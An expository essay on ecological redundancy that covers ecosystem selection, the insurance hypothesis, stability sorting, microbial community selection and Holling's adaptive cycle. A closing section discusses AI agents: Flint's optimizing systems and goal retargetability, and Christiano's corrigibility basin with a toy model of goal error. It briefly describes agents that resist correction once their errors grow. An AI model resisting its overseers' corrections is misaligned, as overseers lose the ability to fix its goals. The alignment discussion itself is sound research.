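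In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. Lewontin thought the argument could predict change at every level of biological organization, because its logic does not require the individuals to be organisms.

Ecosystems vary, as natural selection requires. Two lakes in the same valley, for example, can have different numbers of grazing species. Ecosystems also differ in how long they last. Reproduction and heredity are harder to find. Seeds, insects and fungal spores leave a forest separately, and a new clearing receives them from several forests, so the community that grows there has no single parent to resemble.

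Mixed parentage also reduces variation. Suppose the number of species per function varies among ponds with variance V. If each new pond has the average number of k old ponds chosen at random, the variance among new ponds is V/k. With ten parents each, 90% of the variance disappears in one generation, leaving little for selection among ponds to act on. Lenton, Kohler and colleagues point out in *Survival of the Systems* (2021) that organisms avoid this problem because they inherit genes as separate particles that do not blend.

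A few small ecosystems reproduce nearly whole. In some microbial mats, members secrete compounds that bind the community together, so unrelated species can disperse as a group. Selection among such mats is possible in principle, but it is much less plausible among forests or coral reefs.

### Overlap as a by-product

The simplest explanation for redundancy involves no selection for stability. Each species evolved traits that helped its own members survive and reproduce, and species with different ways of life can have the same side effect on the ecosystem. Plants photosynthesize to feed themselves, and together they give grazers several sources of food. Similarly, several bird species eat spruce budworm because the caterpillars are good food, regardless of the effect on the forest.

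Selection for individual advantage can even restore a function after most of the organisms performing it die. Some microbes use energy to turn nitrogen gas into a form that plants can use, and part of it leaks to their neighbours. Lenton and colleagues describe how this limits the microbes' numbers, because as they become common, usable nitrogen becomes plentiful and their advantage shrinks. The same process should work in reverse. If a drought killed most of them, usable nitrogen would become scarce, and any surviving species able to make it would gain an advantage.

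Competition limits how redundant species can be. *Selection on stability across ecological scales* (Borrelli, Allesina and colleagues, 2015) cites models in which the number of species that can coexist at equilibrium is no greater than the number of resources they compete for. Two identical species would therefore be unlikely to last together. Species that do coexist usually differ in some way, such as their food, their season or the temperatures they tolerate.

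These differences can make a species a better or worse backup. In Holling's savanna, for example, drought-resistant grasses can replace the productive ones in a drought, but not vice versa.

### The insurance hypothesis

Yachi and Loreau (1999), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment*, formalized the benefit of such differences as the insurance hypothesis. An ecosystem with many species is more likely to have some that keep functioning when others fail. Diversity can make total production steadier, and can also raise average production if the species suited to current conditions account for more of it.

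The steadying effect depends on how differently the species respond. Suppose n species produce the same amount on average and fluctuate equally, with a correlation of ρ between any two of them. The relative variation of their total is then that of a single species multiplied by

√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

If one species varies by 40% of its average, the total for four such species varies by only 20% when their fluctuations are unrelated. If their fluctuations have a correlation of 0.5, the total varies by 32%, and adding more species cannot bring the variation below 28%. Adding species that all fail in the same drought therefore provides little insurance.

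This calculation describes a benefit to the whole ecosystem, but it does not explain how the species came to be there or why they remain. A plant benefits from the steadier conditions whether or not it contributes to them, so they give a contributing plant no advantage over its neighbours.

Holling's comparison of antelope species to an investor's portfolio hides this difficulty, because an investor can move money between holdings. Suppose one plant multiplies by 2.0 in wet years and 0.3 in dry years, and another does the reverse. If someone reset the two plants to equal amounts every year, their total would grow by 15% a year whatever the weather, since the average of 2.0 and 0.3 is 1.15. Nobody does this in a savanna, so each plant multiplies by 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6 over one wet and one dry year, and both eventually die out.

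The insurance lasts only if something else keeps both plants in the ecosystem. Their seeds might survive bad years in the soil, for example, or each plant might face less competition when it is rare. These are advantages to the plants themselves, which selection on individuals can favour.

### Hedging by individuals

Selection on individuals can also favour organisms that do reasonably well in every kind of year. The table compares a specialist with a hedger when good and bad years are equally common. Each number is the factor by which a population multiplies in a year.

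| | Good year | Bad year | Average | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.15 | 0.77 |
| Hedger | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.08 |

The specialist has the higher average growth but shrinks in the long run. Population growth compounds from year to year, so the long-run annual growth factor is the geometric mean, which is √(2.0 × 0.3) = 0.77 for the specialist and √(1.3 × 0.9) = 1.08 for the hedger. After ten good and ten bad years, 1,000 specialists become about 6, while 1,000 hedgers become about 4,800.

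The specialists' higher average is misleading because it depends on a few very lucky sequences of years that produce enormous numbers. Averaged over every possible sequence of 20 years, 1,000 specialists become about 16,400. In a single random sequence, however, they have only a 13% chance of increasing at all, and a 2% chance of ending up more numerous than an equal starting number of hedgers.

With these numbers, the specialist grows faster than the hedger in the long run if more than about 72% of years are good. For hedging to have an advantage, bad years must also strike the whole population together. If half the places where a plant grows have a good year and the other half a bad one, and seeds spread evenly among them all, the specialist grows by 15% every year and the hedger by 10%. Selection therefore favours hedging against frequent, widespread droughts much more than against rare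 or local ones.

A lineage can do even better by producing variety. Suppose every plant, regardless of its own type, makes half its seeds suited to wet years and half to dry years. The lineage then grows by 15% every year, because each generation restores the equal mixture that separate species could not maintain. Similarly, a mammal inherits all five of its temperature controls together, so selection can favour the whole set. Separate species in a savanna do not share offspring, so a wet-year grass cannot replenish a dry-year one.

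Individual hedging may still explain some of the parallel routes in food webs, since a varied diet protects an animal from shortages and adds links to the web. But it does not explain why several species fill the same role. A species that hedges successfully could even replace two specialists, leaving only one species in that role.

### Sorting by persistence

Redundancy could also be common because ecosystems without it tend to collapse. Borrelli and colleagues call this process systemic selection, and Toman and Flegr (2017) call a broader version stability-based sorting. It works as long as new communities keep forming and some kinds last longer than others, even if communities do not reproduce.

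Suppose redundant and fragile communities form equally often, but the redundant ones last 90 years on average and the fragile ones 10. At any given moment, about 90% of communities will be redundant, although half of all those that ever formed were fragile. A survey of living ecosystems is therefore biased toward those that last. Borrelli and colleagues suggest that if sorting has been important, samples taken at fixed places through time should differ from ecosystems alive today.

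Borrelli and colleagues call the process nonadaptive because it favours the same internally stable arrangements in any environment. They compare it to the abundance of hydrogen, whose nuclei have never been seen to decay, and the rarity of francium, whose nuclei decay quickly. This difference in abundance is not a result of adaptation.

Hierarchies among hens are a direct example of how a pattern can become common because it lasts, without reproducing. Ivan Chase and W. Brent Lindquist recorded every peck as groups of hens formed their hierarchies. Sometimes hen A attacked B, B attacked C and C attacked A, but these circles soon broke up. Arrangements in which one hen dominated the other two, and the second dominated the third, lasted more than 20 times as long on average. Most hierarchies therefore end up as a simple ranking.

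The evidence from food webs is less direct. Three species can be linked by who eats whom in 13 ways, and the most common patterns in 50 real food webs were those most likely to be stable in simulations. The predators in 57 feeding experiments also tended not to combine a high attack rate with a long handling time for each prey, which promotes violent population cycles. These results fit the idea that unstable arrangements disappear, but evolution within each species might also have shaped the predators' feeding.

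Assembly, the process by which species join a community, can leave patterns similar to those left by selection for stability. Borrelli and colleagues acknowledged this, and in 2018 Daniel Maynard and colleagues showed in simulations that the way new species enter can produce some of the patterns ecologists had read as signs of such selection. For instance, if most newcomers descend from species already present, they will tend to share food and enemies with their relatives. The food web would then have parallel routes from the start, whether or not those routes helped the web persist.

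Sorting also might not favour redundancy. Borrelli and colleagues describe a strict kind of stability in which a community returns to equilibrium however strong its interactions are, as long as helpful interactions stay helpful and harmful ones stay harmful. Simple food chains have this property, but they lose it when animals feed at more than one level. Sorting could therefore favour chains with few routes if the main danger is a change in interaction strengths, and webs with many routes if it is the loss of a species. Feeding at more than one level is common in nature, so sorting for this strict stability cannot be the only influence on food webs.

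Sorting may also limit the number of species in each role. In models of food webs with several levels, about one predator species can coexist for every three prey species. Borrelli and colleagues show that freshwater invertebrate communities have roughly this ratio. If the models are right, a community with many more predator species would lose some of them, even if they would be useful as replacements.

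### Can persistence build anything new?

Simple sorting removes fragile arrangements but creates no new ones. Lenton and colleagues argue that persistence can also lead to new features, because a system that lasts has more time to acquire ones that help it last longer. A system that recovers from a partial collapse may keep the useful features it already had, while a complete collapse would erase them. This process is slow because its trials mostly happen one after another, whereas selection in a reproducing population can act on many variants at once.

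One proposal is that selection acts on feedback loops, which can survive while the species in them change. Savannas in South America, Africa, India and Australia work in similar ways with different species. Grass feeds fires and grazing animals, which kill young trees and leave more room for grass. Grasslands have spread through such feedbacks to cover about a third of the Earth's productive land in the last 35 million years or so.

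Lenton and colleagues cite an argument that flammability is a property of the whole system, since a single plant seems more likely to adapt by resisting fire. But a grass that regrows after a fire may benefit directly when the fire kills a tree that was shading it. Selection on individual grasses might then be enough to explain the spread of grassland, so that spread would not show that selection acts on ecosystems.

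Lenton and colleagues suggest that coral reefs and rainforests are rich in species because recycling nutrients efficiently requires many roles, each of which can support many species. Redundancy would then begin as a by-product of recycling rather than as a target of selection, though it might later help the system survive. They acknowledge that nobody has yet properly formalized or tested the theory. One difficulty is that the standard equation for separating levels of selection counts objects, whereas a feedback loop is a pattern of relationships.

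### Loops that reward their members

Ulanowicz describes another kind of selection inside ecosystems, which would tend to reduce redundancy. In an autocatalytic loop, each member helps the next, and the last helps the first. For example, algae grow on the leaves of bladderworts, a group of water plants. Tiny crustaceans eat the algae, and the plants trap and digest some of the crustaceans.

If a change in the algae lets them feed more crustaceans, the plant catches more food and grows more leaves, which gives the algae more room. Ulanowicz argues that this loop therefore favors changes that strengthen it. It also favors changes that bring in more resources, so it draws in ever more from its surroundings, a tendency he calls centripetality. Two loops that depend on the same limited supply begin to compete.

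This process would concentrate flow on the most effective participants and deprive the weaker routes of it, much as one would expect from the maximum power principle. In Ulanowicz's account, dissipation and decay counteract this tendency. Redundancy is therefore partly what growth has not yet eliminated, although he believes ecosystems need it to survive.

Whether a loop can select its members depends on which members benefit. Suppose one strain of algae gives up 5% of its growth to feed crustaceans better, and the healthier plant increases the growth of all its algae by 2%. That strain now grows about 3% more slowly, while its neighbours grow 2% faster, so it declines relative to them even though it strengthens the loop. It could still succeed if it had a leaf or a whole plant to itself. A strain that makes better use of the plant doesn't have this problem, because it keeps the benefit.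 Loops should therefore be much more reliable at favouring members that take more from them than at favouring members that give more.

### Breeding communities in the laboratory

In 1960, the marine biologist M. J. Dunbar proposed that selection acts on whole ecosystems and gradually makes them more stable. He contrasted stable tropical ecosystems with unstable ones in colder regions. The contrast is weak evidence for selection, because strong seasons alone could make populations fluctuate more. Experiments can test more directly whether communities can evolve as units.

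Swenson, Wilson and Elias (2000), in *Artificial ecosystem selection*, selectively bred small laboratory ecosystems. In this kind of experiment, researchers grow many microbial communities, choose those that score best on some trait, and use them to start the next round. Swenson and colleagues reported that part of the variation among the ecosystems was heritable. Goodnight (2000), in *Heritability at the ecosystem level*, interpreted the result as showing that selection can act on ecosystems.

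Arias-Sánchez, Vessman and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities*, note that in Swenson's two studies from 2000, some of the unselected controls also improved, and overall performance did not differ significantly from its starting level.

*The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection* (Yu, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) combined 13 experiments from seven publications that compared selection with choosing communities at random. On average, selection changed the target trait by about 28% in the intended direction, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 7% change in the wrong direction to a 76% improvement. One experiment strongly influenced the average. It selected communities for their ability to break down an antifungal drug, and they became about nine times as good at it as the controls. Without that experiment, the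 average falls to 9%, with an interval that just includes zero.

Selection worked better when experimenters kept the chosen communities separate instead of mixing them before the next round. Mixing removes most of the differences among new communities, as it does among ponds with many parents. Selection also worked better with more communities in each line. But the two largest effects came from one publication, whose experiments each had a single selected line and used many communities without mixing them. These effects are therefore weak evidence about either factor on its own.

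Another obstacle is that microbes pass through many generations in each round. As with the fast and thrifty sugar-eating cells, selection within a community can then favour strains that contribute little to the trait the experimenters want.

Arias-Sánchez and colleagues designed a method to reduce these problems. They assembled 29 communities, each with four bacterial species from a pool of 11, and grew them for four days on an industrial pollutant. They then separated the species of the ten best communities, froze them, and assembled 29 new communities that resembled the winners, often with one species exchanged. They also penalized communities that lost species. After 18 rounds, the five best communities broke down 73% of the pollutant, compared with 62% for the best at the start and 63% for those descended from randomly chosen communities.

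This is a clear success, but the process had little in common with natural reproduction. The researchers controlled exactly what each new community inherited, and they found little sign that the bacteria themselves had evolved. Selection was mostly a search through a short list, since they tested 167 of the 174 species combinations their method allowed.

Selecting for performance did not seem to favour redundancy. A pair of species broke down the pollutant at least as well as the best community of four, while all 11 species together did worse than some species alone. In *Artificial selection of simulated microbial ecosystems* (2007), interactions among organisms usually contributed to the response to selection, but a single species often took over when it could easily solve the problem alone. *Multi-Generation Ecosystem Selection of Rhizosphere Microbial Communities* (2023) describes eight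 generations of selection on soil microbes for their effect on the growth of thale cress, a common laboratory plant. The plants responded, although their growth varied greatly between generations even in sterile soil. The number of microbial species fell during the early generations, but some of that loss may have come from transferring small samples of soil.

The 13 experiments in the meta-analysis selected for traits such as enzyme activity, microbial biomass and leaf colour. None selected for recovery or survival, and spare species contribute little to a community kept in steady conditions. Researchers could remove a random species from each community in every round and breed new communities from those that best maintained their function. If redundancy rose more than in randomly chosen controls, this would show that selection among communities can produce it. To test whether sorting is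 enough, they could repeat the experiment without breeding, replace each failed community with a new random one, and see whether redundant communities still accumulated.

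## Do ecosystems pass through cycles of growth, collapse and reorganization?

Holling thought that the same ecosystem loses spare routes at some times and regains them at others. He proposed an "adaptive cycle" in which an ecosystem grows, becomes productive but rigid, collapses, and reorganizes from whatever is left. He first described the cycle in 1986, and he and Lance Gunderson developed it in their 2002 book *Panarchy*. In his memoir *A Journey of Discovery* (2006), Holling recalls that the idea came from comparing 20 to 30 histories of crisis-ridden forests, fisheries, farms and other managed systems.

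### One forest through four phases

The four phases are growth, conservation, release and reorganization. A fir forest in budworm country would pass through them roughly as follows.

Growth begins after an outbreak opens the canopy. Light and nutrients are plentiful, so young fir, birch and spruce grow quickly, and the weather affects each seedling more than competition from its neighbours does.

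In the conservation phase, the canopy closes and growth slows. Fir gradually crowds out its competitors, and wood and needles hold a large share of the nutrients. *Panarchy theory and application* (Allen, Angeler and colleagues, 2014) describes the growth phase as brief and the conservation phase as longer.

Release comes when budworm or fire kills the mature trees within a few years. The nutrients they held return to the soil.

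During reorganization, microbes and surviving plants take up these nutrients before rain washes them away, while survivors and newcomers compete for the open ground. The old forest may grow back, or a different mixture of species may take over.

*The adaptive cycle*, a review by Sundstrom and Allen (2019) that defends the idea, distinguishes the phases by their potential, connectedness and resilience. Potential is the range of options open to the system, which depends on its stock of nutrients, biomass and species. Connectedness is how strongly the parts of the system are controlled by one another rather than by outside conditions. Resilience here means ecological resilience.

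| Phase | Potential | Connectedness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | low | low | high |
| Conservation | high | high | low |
| Release | low | high | low |
| Reorganization | high | low | high |

Potential is high during reorganization because the freed nutrients and the surviving species could combine in many ways.

### Why efficiency and fragility should rise together

Late in the growth phase, the species that make the best use of current conditions have displaced many of the others, and most nutrients flow along established routes. Few nutrients are left for a new species that might do better in a drought. The ecosystem has become more efficient by losing alternatives, much as the Florida wetland would if fish became the only route from prawns to alligators.

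Close connections can also spread damage. Suppose patches of forest lie in a row, and a fire passes from one patch to the next only if the next has enough fuel. If a random half of the patches have enough fuel, a fire that starts in one of them burns 3 patches on average. If 90% have enough, it burns 19. A modest increase in fuel therefore turns local fires into large ones. Putting out small fires makes large ones more likely because it lets fuel build up everywhere.

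But connections can also protect an ecosystem. Sundstrom and Allen themselves note that strong links between the parts of an ecosystem buffer it against outside variation, and MacArthur expected extra links in a food web to stabilize its populations. Whether a mature ecosystem is more fragile than a young one is therefore an empirical question that depends on which effect is stronger.

### Panarchy

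An ecosystem contains many cycles at once. In a boreal forest, needles and the insects that eat them change over centimetres and days, trees over metres and decades, and the forest biome over hundreds of kilometres and millennia. Holling and his colleagues called a linked set of such cycles a panarchy, after the Greek god Pan and the word "hierarchy".

Small, fast cycles can upset larger ones, an effect known in the theory as "revolt". A fire in one stand can burn a whole landscape if the neighbouring stands are all mature and full of fuel. Large, slow cycles supply material that helps smaller ones recover, an effect known as "remember". A burned stand regrows from seeds in the surrounding forest and from soil that took centuries to form. Small collapses at different times can protect the larger system, because they leave gaps in the fuel and nearby sources of seed.

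Holling used the budworm simulation to study how fast and slow processes set the length of a cycle. With the 35 bird species at normal numbers, outbreaks came every 40 to 50 years, and this interval held until bird density fell by more than 70%. The simulated forest then switched to a cycle of about 15 years, set by the growth of foliage, or one of more than 100 years, set by the trees' generation time. This result measures the spare predation in the model, which may differ from the amount in the real forest.

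Holling also looked for signs of separate scales in the body weights of birds and mammals. He reasoned that if a few processes of very different sizes dominate a landscape, animals should cluster around a few body sizes, with gaps between them. He found eight or more clusters in data from boreal regions. The statistician Bryan Manly found at most two in the same data, and Siemann and Brown found none. Holling replied that standard statistical methods are too conservative for the task and that Siemann and Brown had addressed the wrong question. Later studies by his colleagues reported clusters in other ecosystems and found that endangered and invasive species tend to have body sizes close to the gaps.

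The clusters would support only part of the theory even if everyone accepted them. They would suggest that ecosystems have a few dominant scales, but the processes at each scale could be steady instead of growing and collapsing.

### Two traps

Some systems stay out of the cycle. In a poverty trap, potential, connectedness and resilience are all low. Overgrazed land that has lost its soil and seeds, for example, has too little left to rebuild from. In a rigidity trap, all three are high. The system has plenty of resources and tight control, and it resists disturbance so well that it cannot change even when change would help.

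Holling saw a social trap of this kind in the management of the Florida Everglades, where the authorities had responded to four crises in over 80 years mostly by increasing spending and control. By 2006 they had begun an eight-billion-dollar restoration. In such a trap the institutions are highly resilient, but the land they manage may not be.

The traps also make the theory harder to test. If each of the three quantities can be high or low, there are eight combinations. The four phases account for four and the traps for two more, so only two would be unexpected under the theory.

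### Ulanowicz's version

In 1997, Ulanowicz made two of the axes of Holling's cycle measurable. He replaced stored capital with biomass, and the degree of organization with the mutual information of the flows, which is ascendency divided by total system throughput. Mutual information measures how much knowing the origin of a unit of energy or matter helps to predict its destination.

An ecologist could then plot a forest's biomass, in grams per square metre, against its mutual information, in bits, repeat the measurements over the years, and see whether the points trace a loop. According to Sundstrom and Allen, Ulanowicz used his theory to test the cycle and concluded that the two fundamentally agreed.

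These axes do not measure quite the same things as Holling's. Just after a fire, a forest may have many possible futures but very little biomass. Mutual information can also fall as a network gains links. In the earlier network with two sources and two sinks, it is 1 bit when material follows two separate routes and 0 when it spreads equally over all four possible routes. The second arrangement is therefore more connected by link count but less connected by mutual information. Ulanowicz's version also has no axis for resilience, so it cannot show on its own whether the organized forest is the fragile one.

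Ecologists would also need to estimate a whole food web's flows repeatedly over a full cycle, but Sundstrom and Allen report that such records are missing even for well-studied waters. They describe two model studies from 2017 with different results. In one, both ascendency and mutual information increased over evolutionary time and dropped during turbulent periods. In the other, mutual information rose as food webs developed but ascendency had no consistent trend. Sundstrom and Allen also criticize some work on ascendency for removing major disturbances from the data, which makes it impossible to see a collapse.

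### A test on Baltic plankton

Plankton communities develop and break up within months, so researchers can observe many cycles in a few years. Angeler, Allen and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the adaptive cycle*, used records of Baltic Sea phytoplankton from 1994 to 2011 and treated the spring and summer blooms as separate cycles. The data supported their predictions that the two blooms contain distinct communities, that each type of bloom develops in a similar way every year, and that its species change over the long term.

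However, the predictions are a weak test of the cycle, because ordinary seasonal change would produce the same results. Light, temperature and nutrients follow a similar course every year, so communities should appear in a regular sequence, and slow changes in the sea would alter the species. A more demanding test would be whether blooms become easier to disrupt as they mature.

### Measuring all three quantities

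Zu Castell and Schrenk (2020), in *Computing the adaptive cycle*, developed a method that needs only a record of how each part of a system changes over time. For every pair of species, they calculated transfer entropy, which measures how much one species' past helps to predict the other's next value, beyond what can be predicted from the other's own past. They then drew a network in which each significant transfer became a link.

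The researchers applied Ulanowicz's formulas to this network, using capacity to measure potential and ascendency to measure connectedness. They measured resilience with the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes how the network's parts are linked. They inferred the flows of information in these networks from the data, so they did not have to measure energy or matter.

They tried the method on three kinds of system.

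| System | Parts | Record | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated evolution | 24 genotypes | 5,000 steps | Connectedness peaked when resilience was low |
| Germany, Greece and Italy | 19 indicators each | 12 years | Rises and breakdowns around the euro crisis |
| Kansas plants | 39 species | 14 years | Two breakdowns, one outside the expected pattern |

The Kansas plants grew in an experimental plot that researchers burned in spring 2008, 2011 and 2014. Potential and connectedness fell after the first fire, rose after the second, and peaked in 2013. Both then broke down a year before the third fire, and resilience did not recover, although the theory predicts that it should. Zu Castell and Schrenk attributed the breakdown to drought, because rainfall had been very low in 2012 and the most central species tolerated drought poorly.

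They concluded that the results supported the adaptive cycle overall. But they could not confirm one of the theory's more specific claims, that release and reorganization are generally shorter than growth and conservation.

### How much the measurements show

The plant record is short for such a large network. The researchers built each network from six yearly surveys, interpolated to 18 points. The 39 species have 1,482 possible links (39 × 38), and the researchers accepted links at the 5% significance level, so about 74 would pass by chance even if no species affected any other. Successive networks also shared five of their six surveys, which makes it hard to tie a breakdown to one year's weather.

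The formulas themselves can make resilience move opposite to connectedness. The resilience measure divides by the largest transfer in the network at the time. If every transfer doubles and the pattern of links stays the same, potential and connectedness double and resilience halves. Zu Castell and Schrenk took the opposite movement in the simulation as a match with the theory, but it could come partly from this scaling.

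The resilience score can also rise when a network splits into disconnected parts. Four members in a ring, with equal transfers of 1 in both directions between neighbours, have a score of 1. Cutting two opposite links leaves two isolated pairs and raises the score to 2, because the method leaves out the zero eigenvalues that show a network is disconnected. In the simulation, the networks with only a few links scored as more resilient. The score does not measure how large a disturbance would have to be to push an ecosystem into another regime.

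Zu Castell and Schrenk have released their method as software, and later case studies have covered microbial communities as well as ecosystems and economies. More case studies would help most if researchers also ran the method on random data without cycles, because any fluctuating quantity rises and falls, and some series will seem to pass through growth and release by chance.

### Fitting the phases afterwards

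Greece shows how easily an observer can fit the phases to events after they happen. The method placed its economy in a growth phase from 2011, just as the interest rate on its government bonds rose steeply because investors were losing confidence. Zu Castell and Schrenk explained the mismatch by saying that European rescue measures had separated the economy's development from investors' judgement of it. This may be true, but they counted Germany's bond rates as support when those rates matched the phases. The comparison cannot count against the cycle if agreement is treated as support and disagreement as a sign of outside interference.

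Systems can also skip phases or pass through them in unexpected ways. In the simulation, some breakdowns changed which genotypes were present, but others left the community's composition intact. Zu Castell and Schrenk interpreted the second kind as internal reorganization. Sundstrom and Allen write that movement through the phases is "not rigid or predetermined". This flexibility is appropriate in a description of how ecosystems often behave, but a theory that allows any order of events cannot predict which order will occur.

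Another problem is that Holling derived the cycle by comparing systems with a history of crisis, and this comparison cannot show how many other systems never collapse. Royama's reanalysis has also cast doubt on his best-known case, the budworm forest.

There is even less evidence that societies go through such cycles. *Resilience and adaptive cycles* (2002), a chapter in *Panarchy*, draws parallels between ecological and social systems, and Holling's *From Complex Regions to Complex Worlds* (2004) describes both as growing, adapting, transforming and eventually collapsing. In his 2006 memoir, Holling placed American politics at the destructive end of the mature phase. He then described the debate after that year's midterm elections as just what panarchy predicts, but did not say what kind of election result would have been inconsistent with it.

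The comparison also hides differences in how systems recover. Sundstrom and Allen observe that species that survive a crash can help rebuild the ecosystem, but a company that fails usually disappears and others replace it. Unlike trees, people can also anticipate a collapse and change the rules to prevent it.

### The defenders' case

One reply is that the cycle was meant as a metaphor. Gunderson and Holling themselves warned against seeing adaptive cycles everywhere. A metaphor can still be useful, for example by reminding a forester that risk may build up during a long quiet period, but it gives no reason to expect a particular forest to collapse.

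Sundstrom and Allen take the opposite view. They acknowledge the lack of evidence from real data, but argue that adaptive cycles are real and occur in all complex adaptive systems, because a system's own development produces them. They cite similar patterns in many fields, such as a simulated ecosystem in which changes in the links between species drove growth and collapse. The simulation supports their mechanism, at least in a model, but other examples are less helpful. In one laboratory experiment they cite, predator and prey populations sometimes fluctuated chaotically, sometimes cycled regularly, and sometimes settled at an equilibrium. The populations that settled did not collapse, so they give little support to the claim that collapse is universal.

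Their proposal for better tests is more promising. They suggest first identifying an ecosystem's scales from the gaps in animal body sizes, then tracking simple measures such as biomass within each scale. Biomass should rise quickly during reorganization and growth and level off during conservation. Choosing the scales beforehand would stop researchers from searching across scales until they find a cycle. It would also address a problem with testing panarchy, which is that under the theory a forest's total biomass can stay steady while small patches collapse and regrow.

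Holling argued that his critics used records that were too short. He said a test on budworm needs about 150 years of data to cover several generations of trees, and his critics had 45. He was defending alternative regimes, but the argument applies equally to the cycle. It is reasonable for forests, but defenders can always ask for a longer record, as Hillebrand and colleagues objected in the case of thresholds. Studies of plankton and microbes can avoid this problem because these organisms pass through many generations in a season.

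### An observation that would count against it

A long record of growth and sudden collapse would not be enough to confirm the adaptive cycle. Suppose lightning burns 1% of forest stands every year, whatever their age. Each stand would grow for an average of 100 years before burning, so its history would look like an adaptive cycle. But a 200-year-old stand would be no more fragile than a 20-year-old one, since each would have about a 10% chance of burning in the next decade.

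According to the adaptive cycle, an ecosystem's risk of collapse rises as it matures and its connections tighten. Researchers could test this by growing many similar microbial communities, choosing their measures of connectedness and collapse in advance, and giving communities of different ages the same shock. If mature, highly connected communities collapsed no more often than young ones under several kinds of shock, the cycle's central claim would be wrong for those communities. If the same were true of plankton, grassland and forest, the four phases would only describe what some ecosystems happen to do.

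## What would a basin of attraction mean for an AI agent's goals?

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) also use the picture of a ball in a valley, with an agent's goal in place of an ecosystem. An AI agent is a computer system, such as a robot that tidies a room or a program that books flights, that chooses actions to achieve a result. Its developers want it to keep pursuing the right goal when something disturbs it. They also want to be able to change the goal if they got it wrong, but the more firmly the agent holds a goal, the harder that goal is to change.

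### The square root of two

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a broad basin of attraction towards a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. A team of builders with materials and a blueprint is such a system, because they will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because moving one ball changes where they come to rest.

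Flint's simplest example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly replaces it:

x(next) = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

If the guess x starts at 1, it becomes 1.004, then keeps rising until it reaches 1.414. If someone changes x to 5 while the program is running, x still ends at 1.414.

The formula has a limited basin around 1.414, although Flint writes that the first guess can be any number. Negative guesses close to zero lead to −1.414, whose square is also 2. A guess of 20 overshoots to −11.84 and also ends at −1.414. Guesses above about 22.4 overshoot by more at each step, and the numbers grow without limit. The main part of the basin around 1.414 therefore runs from 0 to about 15.9.

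This program has both kinds of resilience, and they conflict. Near the answer, each step removes 1.6% of the remaining error, so a small error takes about 62 steps to shrink to 37% of its size. Making the steps ten times larger removes 16% of the error each time, so the program recovers faster from small disturbances. But the main part of the basin then ends at about 5.2, so it takes a smaller disturbance to make the program fail.

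*Defining optimization* points out that most definitions of this kind would count any system with an attractor as optimization, however simple the system. Flint counts a ball rolling into a valley as a weak case of optimization, but the shape of the ball's basin doesn't depend on that label.

### Reaching a goal and keeping it

The program can recover from a change to x, but nothing in it reverses a change to the 2 in its formula. If someone replaces the 2 with a 3, the program settles at 1.732, the square root of 3, and recovers from later changes to x much as it did before.

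Flint calls this property retargetability, meaning that a tiny change gives the system a new target that it pursues just as robustly. He illustrates it by adding a robot to the example of the ball in the valley and programming it to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over barriers that would have stopped it rolling, so the ball reaches the bottom despite many more kinds of disturbance. But reversing one sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the top instead.

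An agent can therefore be very good at reaching its goal while the goal is easy to change. A tree is harder to retarget than the robot, because someone would have to alter the genes in all its cells at once to make it grow leaves of a different shape. The many copies of its genes are a form of redundancy that protects the target.

### Three spaces in which a goal can move

Many current AI agents are built around a language model, a program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which developers adjust by training the model on examples, including large amounts of text. No single parameter is the goal, the way the 2 is in Flint's program. Asking whether the goal has a basin therefore requires first choosing what counts as the state and what moves it. There are at least three reasonable choices.

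| | Parameters under further training | Behaviour within one conversation or task | Goals under the agent's own revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The model's parameters | The text and notes so far | The agent's goals and how it interprets them |
| Disturbance | Training on faulty examples | A misleading instruction or an early mistake | An error in a goal, or someone's attempt to change it |
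| Regime | A kind of behaviour that training maintains | A way of acting that the earlier text reinforces | A goal that the agent's revisions preserve |
| Return speed | Training steps until the old behaviour returns | Messages or actions until the agent is back on task | Rounds of revision until the error shrinks |
| Basin size | Largest change that training still reverses | Strongest pressure from which the agent still recovers | Largest error that revision still corrects |

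In the first space, the basin depends on the training as much as on the model. If training stops, the parameters stay wherever the last change left them, like the 3 in the altered program. If developers train the model towards something else, the valleys move.

In the second space, the parameters stay fixed and only the text changes. A disturbance usually disappears when the conversation ends, unless the agent saves notes and reads them in the next one. The third space concerns agents that reflect on and change their goals, or design their own successors.

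Resilience in one space may not carry over to another. An agent might recover from every misleading message in a conversation, yet lose its goal after a little training on bad examples. A goal that survives training might still change when the agent examines it closely.

### Christiano's ravine

Most of the debate about basins concerns the third space and the retraining between versions of an agent. It centres on corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction. Paul Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word more broadly, for an agent that also helps its overseers find their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control.

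Christiano argued that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction. An agent generally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so any mistake in those preferences passes to the next version. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its overseers' preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseers would want it to understand them better. An agent that starts out close enough to corrigible should therefore help people remove its remaining faults. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, whereas many researchers pictured walking on a balance beam, where any slip would be fatal.

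He thought getting close enough might not be very hard. An agent does not need a detailed model of human values to predict that people want it to stop when they press the off button, or that they do not want it to lie to them.

A small invented model shows what the argument requires. Let e be the error in an agent's goals, where 0 means fully corrigible and 1 means that the agent no longer helps people correct it. In each round of revision, people and the agent remove some error, but they also introduce a new amount, m:

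e(next) = e − 0.5e(1 − e) + m

The factor (1 − e) represents the agent's willingness to help, which becomes resistance when e is greater than 1. If m is 0.08, the basin is broad, and any agent that starts with an error below 0.8 moves towards a stable error of 0.2 rather than zero. Any agent that starts above 0.8 gets steadily worse. If m rises to 0.12, the stable error is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.6. The stable error and the threshold meet in a fold when m is 0.125, and no agent stays corrigible if m is any larger.

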